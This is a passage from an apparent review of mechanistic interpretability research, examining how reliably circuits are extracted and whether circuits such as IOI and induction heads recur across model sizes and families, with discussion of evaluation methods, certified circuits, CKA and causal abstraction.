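All these accuracy figures come from edge-level evaluation, a faithfulness test that keeps only the selected edges intact. Source-level evaluation is more lenient because it keeps every outgoing edge of a component if the search selected at least one of them. For example, if the search selects five of a head's 200 outgoing edges, an edge-level test replaces the values on the other 195 with values from a corrupted prompt, while a source-level test leaves all 200 intact.

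A circuit's accuracy can differ greatly between edge level and source level. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges found in all five conditions were about 12% accurate at edge level and 97% accurate at source level, a gap of 85 percentage points. In Pythia-70M, the gap was 22 points. These figures are for the strict core, which is an incomplete circuit, so the gap would usually be smaller for a complete one.

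Source-level evaluation can hide differences between circuits, because two circuits with the same heads but different connections between them would get the same score. A high source-level score is good evidence that the search found useful components, but weak evidence that it found the right connections.

### Could these tests detect a real difference?

A finding of no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. If the prompt began with one cue, the model had to copy a word from earlier in the prompt. If it began with the other, the model had to ignore the rest of the context and give an answer it had memorised during training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating attention heads damaged only the copying and ablating MLP blocks damaged only the memorised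 answers, which confirmed that the rules used different components.

The researchers then ran the same analysis on these six models. IoU averaged 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct, but mechanisms that compete inside a real language model may be harder to separate.

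The study is also limited to one model family and mainly one task. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement found the same broad transfer, but the circuits for rarer words were no longer consistently larger. ACDC keeps or removes an edge at every token position at once, so it would miss two bands using the same edge at different positions. It would also miss differences between features inside a component. The Pythia-70M results are less reliable because the model could barely do the copying task (30–67% accuracy).

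Under corrupted-value ablation, circuits kept a small advantage on their own band, equivalent to 1.6–2.9 percentage points. This advantage disappeared with zero ablation, but that method also reduced the larger models to near-zero accuracy, which left little difference to measure. A slight but real specialisation is therefore hard to rule out.

In other settings, different circuits do accompany different behaviour. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) scored the edges of Gemma-2 2B on 64 kinds of addition problem, with one to eight digits in each number. The edge rankings for problems with a longer first number clustered separately from those for problems with a longer second number. The model also tended to do better when the first number was longer, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. Sun takes this as a sign that the link may be causal.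 A more direct test would be to run each group's circuit on the other group's problems, as was done for the word-frequency bands.

### Retraining a feature dictionary

Attribution graphs have an additional source of variation, because researchers must train the dictionary that supplies the nodes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one MLP block in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features.

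Paulo and Belrose saw the same problem in several layers of three language models and with two datasets. TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the largest activations, varied more than an older design that penalises the total amount of activation. The researchers conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break up a model's activations, but that it should not be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

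A feature's absence from a second model's dictionary is therefore very weak evidence that the model lacks that feature. The 30% figure is for SAEs, and the transcoders used in most attribution graphs could be more or less stable.

### Keeping the edges that recur

The simplest remedy is to extract the circuit several times and keep the edges found in most of the extractions. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend doing this with at least three extractions, or five for models with a billion parameters or more. In their experiments, this kind of majority vote raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

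The threshold should not be too strict. If a model has two interchangeable routes and the search picks each one half the time, requiring an edge to appear in every extraction would remove both. This may be why the edges found in all five conditions did so poorly in Pythia-1.4B.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn voting into a method with a mathematical guarantee. It works with any search algorithm:

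1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability p.
2. Run the search on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component or edge is selected.
4. Include it if its share of the votes is reliably above a threshold τ, exclude it if the share of votes against it is reliably above τ, and otherwise abstain. Anything with an abstention stays out of the circuit.

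The guarantee covers up to r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. For most of their image experiments, Anani and colleagues use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. This is because replacing one image doesn't affect the 60% of runs in which random deletion removes it. The vote share can change by at most 0.4, so a share above 0.95 stays above 0.55, which is still a majority. With two edits, only 36% of runs are sure to be unaffected, and the majority could flip.

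Anani and colleagues state, with 99.9% confidence, that the certified circuit remains unchanged. Their proof shows only that the majority stays on the same side, which is slightly weaker. A share that fell from 0.96 to 0.60 would still be a majority but would no longer reach τ, so the method would abstain if rerun on the edited dataset.

For GPT-2 small, certification with EAP-IG as the search algorithm gave guarantees for 8 to 59 edits. These guarantees required deleting 95% or 99% of the examples in each run. With 100 prompts per task, deleting 99% leaves about one prompt on average. The certified IOI circuit was as accurate as the best ordinary EAP-IG circuit on similar prompts and had 58% fewer edges, but it still kept about 4,200 edges, or 12.9% of the model's total.

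The method also gave very repeatable results on image models. Anani and colleagues ran it 40 times on each of 100 ImageNet classes and found a mean IoU of 0.973 between runs. This is an experimental result, separate from the guarantee. The runs used the same network and images and differed only in their random deletions. Since each run already combines 1,000 searches, high agreement is not surprising. Repeating the method this way is a much easier test than changing the prompts, as Méloux and colleagues and Bayat Makou and colleagues did.

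The guarantee applies to one trained network, one search algorithm, one ablation method and one group of settings. It doesn't rule out other circuits that would do the task equally well. Retraining changes the weights, so a certified circuit may not exist in a retrained network.

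## What must match before two models can be said to share a circuit?

Two circuits from the same model are built from the same components, so researchers can count the edges they share. Separately trained models have no common list of components. In GPT-2 small, layer 9, head 6 is one of the three name movers in the IOI circuit, but that label doesn't identify the corresponding head in another model. Researchers must therefore decide which components correspond before they can compute the intersection over union (IoU) of circuits from two models.

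### Why component numbers don't carry over

An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping two heads along with all their weights changes only the order of the terms in that sum, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) explains. The twelve heads in a GPT-2 small layer could be in any of 479,001,600 orders without affecting the output. The neurons in an MLP block can be reordered in the same way, provided each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. Training starts from random weights, so a head's number within its layer is arbitrary.

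*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) describes further changes that leave a transformer's output the same. For example, one head can become two with the same attention pattern, each writing half of the original output. The number of heads in a circuit is therefore not a reliable basis for comparison either.

The residual stream has even more freedom, because a researcher can rotate it. Suppose the stream holds just two numbers, (3, 4), and a head reads them with the weights (2, 1). The head receives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. Rotating both by 90 degrees changes the stream to (−4, 3) and the weights to (−1, 2), and the head still receives 10. The whole model behaves as before if the researcher applies the same rotation to every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it. *ARO* (2026) explains that this equivalence is exact in models with RMSNorm,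 a common normalisation step that rescales a vector according to its size. Theus and colleagues show how to rewrite the older LayerNorm so that rotation works there too. A researcher can reorder MLP neurons but generally can't rotate them, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

Separately trained models can differ largely by a rotation of their activations. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, studied nine copies of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds. An SAE trained on one copy's residual stream reconstructed another copy's activations worse than predicting the average would. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two copies, the SAE worked almost as well as on its own model. Without the rotation, a researcher could have concluded that the two copies had no features in common.

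Such corrections are much harder when models have different designs. Pythia-410M has 384 heads in 24 layers, far more than GPT-2 small, so no reordering can match their heads one to one.

### Four levels of matching

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways in which components of two models can correspond: their function, their position, when they form during training, how they relate to other components, and where they lie in the space of possible weights. Trott considers only function strictly necessary. But "function" can mean either what a head appears to do or what the model needs it for. These can differ, so the table lists them separately.

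| Level | What is compared | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Relative depth in the network | Heads resembling name movers are in layers 10–13 of Pythia 1B and 9–12 of OLMoE 1B-7B, and both models have 16 layers |
| Measured behaviour | A score, such as the induction score | In both models, these heads attend more to the right name than to the other one |
| Causal role | What breaks when the part is removed, and which parts feed it | Induction fails in both models without their previous-token heads |
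| Algorithm | The steps, whichever parts carry them out | A model can keep track of the repeated name itself or of its place in the sentence |

Matching at one level doesn't guarantee a match at the next. For example, head 1 in layer 12 of Pythia 1B and head 14 in layer 12 of OLMoE are at the same relative depth but behave differently. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reports that at the end of an IOI sentence, the first attends mainly to the repeated name and the second to the other name.

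The name-mover candidates match in position and behaviour, but not in causal role. Xu ablated the five strongest candidates in each model. In OLMoE, accuracy on IOI fell by 18 percentage points, while removing five random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.5 points on average. In Pythia 1B, accuracy rose by 7 points. Random removals also raised it, by 2.7 points on average with a standard deviation of 4.0, so the rise may not be specific to these heads. But there is no sign that Pythia depends on them as OLMoE does.

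The name-mover candidates may still contribute, though. Ablating Pythia's S-inhibition candidates lowered its score by 33 points, and ablating them together with the name-mover candidates lowered it by 53. This suggests that the two groups are partly redundant, so researchers comparing causal roles should ablate combinations of parts as well as single groups.

Two heads can have the same causal role even though the steps behind them differ. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports this for a single head in GPT-2 small, the name mover at layer 9, head 9. It does the same job whether the sentence begins "When Mary and John" or "When John and Mary", but uses different incoming signals in each case. Induction heads can also be more complicated than the textbook account. In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the simple explanation of these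 heads in a small model accounted for only 35% of the loss, the measure of prediction error. A more general version accounted for 89%, because the heads also used information from sources other than previous-token heads and token embeddings.

Two models can match at a higher level without matching at the lower ones. For example, they can have induction heads at different depths that behave alike and are equally necessary. Different heads could also carry out the same algorithm. A claim that two models share a circuit should therefore specify the level at which they match.

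### Testing for a shared algorithm

Causal abstraction is a formal way to test the fourth level. Suppose an algorithm A calculates an intermediate value v and uses it to produce an answer. A researcher chooses an internal value h in the network N that might correspond to v, and two inputs called the base and the source. They run both A and N on the base, but replace v and h with the values they have on the source. In the version given by Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, the network implements the algorithm if

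N(base, with h from source) = A(base, with v from source)

for every pair of inputs. This is activation patching with a prediction attached, since the algorithm specifies in advance what each swap should do.

IOI illustrates why the swap is useful. Take these two sentences:

- Base: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Source: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"

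The answer to both is "Mary". One algorithm could store the repeated name (John) and output the other one. Another could store whether the repeated name came first or second and output the name in the other position. The two algorithms always give the same answer on ordinary sentences like these. But if v comes from the source, the first algorithm still stores "John" and outputs "Mary", while the second now stores "first", treats Mary as the repeated name, and outputs "John". Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small mainly pass on position, which favours the second algorithm.

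Real networks rarely pass on every pair. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) uses interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

The choice of h causes more trouble. An intermediate value is rarely stored in one neuron, so researchers usually train a transformation, called an alignment map, that picks out the relevant directions in the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) showed that if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated, any network can be matched to any algorithm, which makes the test uninformative.

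Sutter and colleagues found that simple linear maps can mislead too. They imagine adding a neuron to an ordinary English model. The neuron records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, but has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect anything. A linear map can combine this neuron with a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping the combined value then makes it look as if the subject's gender determines whether the model outputs "is" or "are". They call this a parasite feature and found real cases in trained models, on tasks involving grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

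Passing the swap test is therefore necessary but not sufficient. When comparing two models, researchers should allow the same kind of map in both, and check that such maps can't also make the models pass the test for an algorithm that neither would plausibly use. Even then, both models might pass the test for several algorithms, as the tiny XOR networks did for Méloux and colleagues.

### Applying one definition to several models

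Most comparisons use the second and third levels, which require less theory. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, defines induction heads in a way that carries over to any transformer, and applies it in three steps:

1. Estimate how many directions each head's output spans across many inputs, and add this up over training. A head that always writes much the same thing gets a low total.
2. Measure each head's selectivity, which is its attention to the token an induction head should attend to, relative to its attention elsewhere. Heads at 50 times or more are candidates.
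3. Ablate all the candidates together, then ablate the same number of random heads from the same layers as a control.

The first step gives only a general sign that a head is specialised. In models with about a billion active parameters, the highest totals belonged to heads in the first two layers that had little to do with induction. Xu therefore applied the second step to every head, and the method relies mostly on steps 2 and 3.

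The test used 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens. In each, a pair of tokens, A and B, appears early and A appears again at the end, after which the model should predict B. The last column of the table comes from a follow-up with a lower selectivity threshold of 10, which removed more heads.

| Model | Candidates | Accuracy before | Candidates removed | Random heads, one draw | Random heads, nine draws |
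|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 of 128 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% | 0.65–36.05% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 of 256 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 of 256 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% | 3.85–15.60% |

Removing the candidate induction heads nearly eliminated induction in all three models. Removing eight or nine previous-token heads also reduced accuracy to 0.30% or less, so induction depends on the same kinds of head in each model. These results don't show that the previous-token heads feed the induction heads directly. Path patching would be needed to establish that. The candidate induction heads were in different layers: 4 and 7 in Pythia; 2, 4 and 12 in OLMo; and 5, 7, 9 and 12 in OLMoE.

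However, the accuracies are very low, and OLMo's fall from 1.00% to 0.05% means only that it went from 20 correct sequences to one. The evidence for OLMoE is better because its candidate heads also mattered on ordinary web text, where removing them did 7.5 times as much damage as removing random heads.

The nine draws differ only in which random heads were removed. In OLMo, accuracy stayed close to 1% every time. In Pythia 1B, one draw lowered accuracy to 0.65% and another raised it to 36.05%, about nine times the baseline. Xu looked into this jump but found no consistent cause.

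A single cut-off for all models is therefore unsafe. If a set of heads counted as a circuit whenever removing it at least halved accuracy, one of the random sets in Pythia 1B would qualify, but none of those in OLMo or OLMoE would. Depending on the draw, a single random control could also have made Pythia's candidates look barely better than chance or very important. It is safer to compare the candidates with many random draws from the same model. Nine are too few for a strong claim, because a set with no special role would still have a one-in-ten chance of doing more damage than all nine. With 99 draws, the chance would be one in a hundred. Xu recommends at least five draws when the control has a large or unexpected effect, but one draw may not reveal that others would differ.

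The count of "three heads in each model" also depends partly on the selectivity threshold. Xu chose a threshold of 50 on Pythia-410M and later checked it on the three larger models. In OLMo, two heads with selectivity above 100 accounted for nearly all of the effect. In Pythia 1B, the three heads above 50 accounted for 94% of it, and accuracy reached zero only after Xu removed all 11 heads above 10.

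Sequence length also matters. A head with a selectivity of 50 gives about 16% of its attention to the right token in a sequence of 256, but about 51% in a sequence of 50. These figures define selectivity as the head's attention to the right token divided by its average attention to all other tokens. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* instead uses perfectly even attention as the baseline in its formula, which would cap selectivity at 255 for a sequence of 256. Yet some of the reported values for previous-token heads are in the millions.

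### Comparing whole activation spaces

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids the problem of pairing up components. It compares how two models arrange the same inputs in their activation spaces, for example the residual stream halfway through each model. The researcher runs both models on n inputs and, for each model, makes an n × n table of the dot products between every pair of activation vectors. After centring the tables to remove the effect of the average activation, CKA measures how similar they are:

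CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

K and L are the centred tables, ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds the products, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. A score of 1 means the tables are identical apart from scale. Because each table has one row and one column per input, the models can have different widths. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) notes that CKA also ignores rotations and overall scale, so the kind of rotation McCann found would not lower the score.

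Some harmless changes alter the score. Stretching one direction in the activation space does so even if the next layer's weights compensate exactly. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that duplicating a feature can too, and that a score from a finite sample covers only the inputs in that sample.

A high CKA score can also hide a missing feature, because directions with large variation dominate the score. Suppose one model's activations on four inputs are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), where the second number encodes which name is repeated. Another model has only the first number, so it lacks the information needed for IOI, but the CKA between the two models is still 0.99.

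Murphy and Zylberberg (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, found that ordinary CKA gives high scores to unrelated random data when there are few inputs and many dimensions. A comparison of residual streams based on 100 prompts could therefore overstate their similarity. Murphy and Zylberberg recommend a debiased version of CKA that corrects for this.

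CKA doesn't measure whether a model uses the information it represents, so a high score is not evidence of a shared causal role. It is more useful for choosing which layers to compare before running ablations. The Congruity test in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) looks for a shared algorithm by combining another similarity measure with interventions. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compares attention heads by their attention patterns. The rows and columns of an attention pattern correspond to the prompt's tokens, so patterns from two models that split the text in the same way can be compared directly, without first undoing any rotation.

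## Does a circuit found in a small model hold in larger ones?

Small models are much easier to analyse than large ones. If larger models contain the same circuits, researchers can work out a circuit in a small model and then only have to check for it in the larger ones. The fairest test compares models within one family, which share a training recipe and differ mainly in size.

### Induction heads at many sizes

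Olsson and colleagues provided the first broad evidence in 2022. They followed 34 transformers of many sizes through training and measured in-context learning, which is how well a model uses earlier text to predict later text. Their score was the difference between the model's prediction errors at the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same window.

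Induction heads are easy to confirm in models of any size, but their importance to in-context learning is less certain in large ones. In small models, Olsson and colleagues found that ablating heads made in-context learning worse. When they changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different point in training, the improvement in in-context learning moved to that point too. For large models, they had mainly the fact that the heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves, which they grade as correlational evidence. Anything else that develops in the same window could also be responsible.

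### Four tasks in the Pythia family

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, compared whole circuits. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens, and its developers saved 154 copies (checkpoints) along the way. There were four tasks:

- IOI
- greater-than
- subject–verb agreement
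- gendered pronouns, where "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" should continue with "he"

At each checkpoint, the researchers scored the edges with EAP-IG and searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, using no more than 5% of the edges. They also tested the 6.9B and 12B models on the tasks, but didn't extract circuits from them because that would have taken too much compute.

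They then scored the heads in each circuit for four known kinds of behaviour.

| Type of head | What it does | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Continues a repeated sequence | The induction score |
| Successor | Raises the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday" | How often the head's weights favour the true successor over every other item |
| Copy suppression | Lowers a word that appeared earlier and that the model is about to predict | How much of the head's effect remains after the researchers ablate everything else it does |
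| Name mover | Copies a name to the output | Wang and colleagues' copying test |

These tests identify heads but don't show whether the heads work together as they do in GPT-2 small. For IOI, Tigges and colleagues therefore used path patching to check three steps of the algorithm. At each step they calculated

share explained = effect of the recognised heads / effect of all heads that could act at that step

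For example, if all the earlier heads that could influence the name movers have a combined effect of 2.0 on the logit difference, and the recognised S-inhibition heads account for 1.2 of that, their share is 60%.

### What stayed the same and what changed

Similar types of attention head appeared at similar points in training at every model size. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and the ability to do the greater-than task followed immediately. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the model learned IOI. The models from 410M to 2.8B learned IOI fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned it about as slowly as the 160M model.

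The IOI algorithm also held from 160M to 2.8B parameters. Name movers and copy suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect on the answer. The shares for the other two steps, from S-inhibition heads to name movers and from induction or duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads, were generally above 50%. The circuits differed slightly between sizes. For instance, only the 160M model's circuit lacked duplicate-token heads.

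The models could differ more than these shares suggest. If known heads explain 55% of a step, the other 45% could work differently in the 160M and 2.8B models. The test for the third step was also lenient. A head qualified if its induction or duplicate-token score was above average, although the researchers inspected the attention patterns by hand as well.

Even within one model, the heads performing a given role changed during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. The main successor head lost its role near the end of training, just as a head in the last layer took over. The model's performance stayed steady throughout.

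Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of nodes in the circuit was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both IOI and subject–verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. Only the greater-than correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level, because the Pythia family has only six sizes in this range, and with six data points a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant. Tigges and colleagues interpret the trend as more heads sharing the same role, rather than each head becoming more specialised.

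Their overlap figures compare checkpoints of the same model, not models of different sizes. They plot the node IoU between each checkpoint's circuit and earlier ones, without giving summary values. Circuits were generally more stable in larger models and fluctuated most in the 70M and 160M models. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated extractions from larger Pythia models overlapped less, which seems to conflict with this result, but they compared edges rather than nodes and changed the prompts rather than the checkpoint. Some of the fluctuation between checkpoints is probably also extraction noise.

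The choice of tasks probably favoured consistency. Tigges and colleagues picked tasks that even small models could learn, and all the models except the 70M one reached about the same performance. On such tasks a larger model gains little by working differently. They warn that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of solutions, may show different trends.

### Grammar in models of up to 12 billion parameters

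A later study, Kumon and Yanaka's *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), tested a more complicated piece of grammar called a filler-gap dependency. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", for example, "who" is the object of "liked", so the sentence can end there. With "that" instead of "who", the sentence needs an object after "liked", such as "her". Kumon and Yanaka patched heads and MLP blocks on seven constructions of this kind in Pythia 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B and in Gemma 3 1B and 12B.

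In Pythia 1B, the same few heads in the middle layers carried the information in all seven constructions. The other four models also had a small set of heads that carried the information in every construction, but in earlier layers. Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B have the same number of layers and gave similar results, which suggests that the position of these heads depends on the model's depth rather than its width.

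When Kumon and Yanaka amplified three of these heads in Pythia 1B, the model became better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, which is good causal evidence that the heads contribute to this ability in that model. The study also shows that models of each size rely mainly on a few heads for this task, but it does not show that those heads carry out the same steps across sizes.

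### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) started with a large model, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. It studied multiple-choice questions from MMLU, where the model has to work out the right answer and then output its letter. The table shows three Chinchilla models' scores on the letter and on the text of the answer. Guessing would score 25%.

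| Model | Scored on the letter | Scored on the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model had learned some of the answers but could not match them to letters. It also failed a test that only required picking the option that contained a given token, which took no factual knowledge. Lieberum and colleagues studied this matching step but not how the model determines the correct answer.

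They first measured how much each component directly raised the right letter's score relative to the other three. Of the model's 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP blocks, 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. They then replaced the activations of all 45 components with those from a question with a different right answer. The model mostly switched to the other question's letter, so this small set carries most of the information about which letter to give.

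The most interesting heads were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copy it to the output. They depend on "content gatherer" heads, which attend to the text of the right answer and bring information about it to the last position. The researchers had less evidence for these earlier parts of the circuit, and their diagram of the full circuit includes connections they did not test.

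To see what the correct letter heads respond to, Lieberum and colleagues compressed each head's queries and keys to three dimensions. This did no harm on ordinary questions. Their hypothesis was that the three dimensions encode an item's place in a list, so that a query for "second item" would match the key at B. If so, the heads should work equally well with other labels. The researchers tried several changes:

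- Changing the punctuation between the options, or removing the introductory sentence, made no significant difference.
- With random letters such as O, E, B and P in place of A, B, C and D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss.
- With the numbers 1 to 4, the heads appeared to contribute nothing, and in informal checks they paid almost no attention to the labels.

The explanation fails most clearly on random letters. The keys and queries pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were weaker, so the heads seem to encode partly a position in a list and partly the specific letters A to D. The result for numbers is harder to interpret because Chinchilla itself did badly on those questions.

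Lieberum and colleagues conclude that the standard methods for locating components work on a model with 70 billion parameters, but that it is still difficult to explain what the components represent. The study doesn't show that a small model's circuit holds in a large one, because the smaller Chinchilla models could not do the task.

### Smaller models that can do multiple choice

Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the 7B model failed because its training data contained few multiple-choice questions, not because the task is inherently hard. Results from later models support this. In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that select the right option in 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, including several sizes of Llama and Qwen-2.5.

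For each attention head, they scored each option by the dot product of the head's query at the end of the prompt and its key at the end of that option's line. In every model they found heads, mostly in the middle layers, whose highest-scoring option was often the right one. On one benchmark, a single head was up to 27.4 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. Ablating such heads reduced accuracy almost to chance.

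These heads did not depend on the label symbols, unlike Chinchilla's correct letter heads. One likely reason is that they match an option's content rather than its label, which is closer to what Chinchilla's content gatherers do. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes other heads that attend to option content, and likewise compares them with the content gatherers.

This is the widest range of model sizes in which researchers have found the same kind of head for a task that large models face. However, Tulchinskii and colleagues chose the best head in each model by its accuracy on sample questions. Each model has hundreds or thousands of heads, so their search shows that at least one behaves in the right way, but provides little evidence about whether the rest of the circuit is the same.

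### Predicting a larger model's circuit

A stricter test is to use the small model's circuit to predict the larger one's. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, do this within the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families:

1. Score every head and MLP block in the small model by its importance to a task. Llama-3 1B has 528 of them.
2. Multiply the list of scores by a matrix W, which converts them into scores for the larger model's components. Llama-3 3B has 700.
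3. Convert the new scores into masks between 0 and 1, and use them to mix clean and corrupted activations in the larger model, much as Edge Pruning does.
4. Adjust W so that the larger model's output stays close to normal while the masks stay small.

Training W requires many runs of the larger model, but predicting a circuit for a new task then requires only the small model's scores. Shao and colleagues trained W on all but one of MIB's tasks and tested it on the one left out. The table gives the average CPR, which would be 1 for a circuit that matched the full model at every size.

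| Models | Untrained W | Trained W | Direct search in the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.87 |

The prediction from Llama-3 1B to 3B beat a direct search, but on IOI and both arithmetic tasks the direct search scored only 0.25 to 0.28, about the same as an untrained W. In the 8B model, where the direct search worked better, the prediction from 1B achieved less than half of the search's gain over an untrained W. In Qwen-2.5, the prediction achieved less than a tenth of that gain. Shao and colleagues' recovery percentages are higher because they don't subtract the untrained score. For multiple choice from Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 1.5B, they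 report that their best prediction recovered 28%, but an untrained W would have recovered 23%.

The tasks left out were also not entirely new. When addition was left out, subtraction was still in the training set, and several of the other tasks shared a multiple-choice format. No other task closely resembled IOI. On IOI, the trained W scored only 0.31 from 1B to 3B, but 0.57 from 3B to 8B, close to the direct search's 0.63.

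The small model's scores contained useful information, since shuffling them before applying W usually lowered the result. Matching each layer to the layers at the same relative depth in the larger model did no better than an untrained W.

All these results are for whole components, which tend to give worse circuits than edges do. A weak prediction could therefore mean that the two models use different circuits, that the scores were too noisy, or that a single matrix can't describe how the components correspond.

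### Above 10 billion parameters

Few studies compare circuits in models this large. Shao and colleagues observe that most circuit discovery uses models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. According to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), models above 70 billion parameters are difficult because they have many more possible combinations of heads across layers, each output depends on more of them, and nobody yet knows how reliable the automated methods are at that size.

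*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports the most direct comparison. Between Llama models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, the IoU of the circuits' edges was 0.82 for modular arithmetic, 0.74 for factual questions and 0.67 for working out what a pronoun refers to. These values are surprisingly high, given that circuits from the same model had a mean IoU of only 0.561 when Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts. The 2026 study paired features whose activations were correlated before counting shared edges, so the result depends on how loosely it paired them. Extracting two circuits from the 7B model and matching them in the same way would give a baseline for interpreting the 0.82.

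The other evidence at this size is narrower. Kumon and Yanaka found similar heads in a 12B model, and Tulchinskii and colleagues found them in models of up to 72B, but neither study traced a complete circuit in a small model and then tested it edge by edge in a large one.

### How far the inference from small to large goes

*Position* (2025), which argues that AI companies should release small versions of their largest models for research, states that findings from small models "reliably generalize". Its reasons are that models' internal representations become more alike as the models get larger and that their capabilities improve smoothly with size.

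Neither reason is enough to show that circuits carry over. Two models can represent the same information but use it differently. Some abilities also don't improve smoothly with size. Chinchilla's accuracy on letters barely changed between 1B and 7B, then rose from 26% to 68% in the largest model, so a researcher with only the two smaller models would have had no circuit to study.

There is good evidence that circuits for simple tasks hold in larger models of the same family. A researcher who knows how Pythia-160M does IOI can expect the 2.8B model to have name movers and S-inhibition heads that work together in a similar way, but they can't tell from the small model which heads these will be or how many there are. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) finds that the design of the attention layers is a better predictor than model size of how widely a circuit is spread, so size may not be the main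 influence on this.

The smallest model in a family can also be unrepresentative of the larger ones. Pythia-70M never learned IOI, and it was also the exception in Bayat Makou and colleagues' patching tests on copying. Before relying on a small model, researchers should check that it does the task about as well as the large one, because if the large model does much better, at least part of its computation must differ.

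Small models lack many of the abilities that people most want to understand in large models. To study one of these abilities, researchers have to start with the smallest model that has it. For matching multiple-choice answers to their letters, the smallest of the Chinchilla models tested that had the ability was the 70B model, but in newer families, models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters have it. Some abilities also take many generated tokens, whereas most circuit methods explain only one token at a time, as Barez and colleagues point out.

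## Do different model families solve the same task with the same circuit?

The Pythia models share their training data and most of their design. Models from different developers usually share neither, so a circuit that recurs across families is better evidence of universality than one that recurs across sizes within one family. Studies that ran the same prompts and methods on several families mostly report differences.

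### Comparing two numbers

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked four Qwen models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B yes-or-no questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". On at least 98% of 1,000 random questions, each model gave the correct answer a higher logit than the incorrect one.

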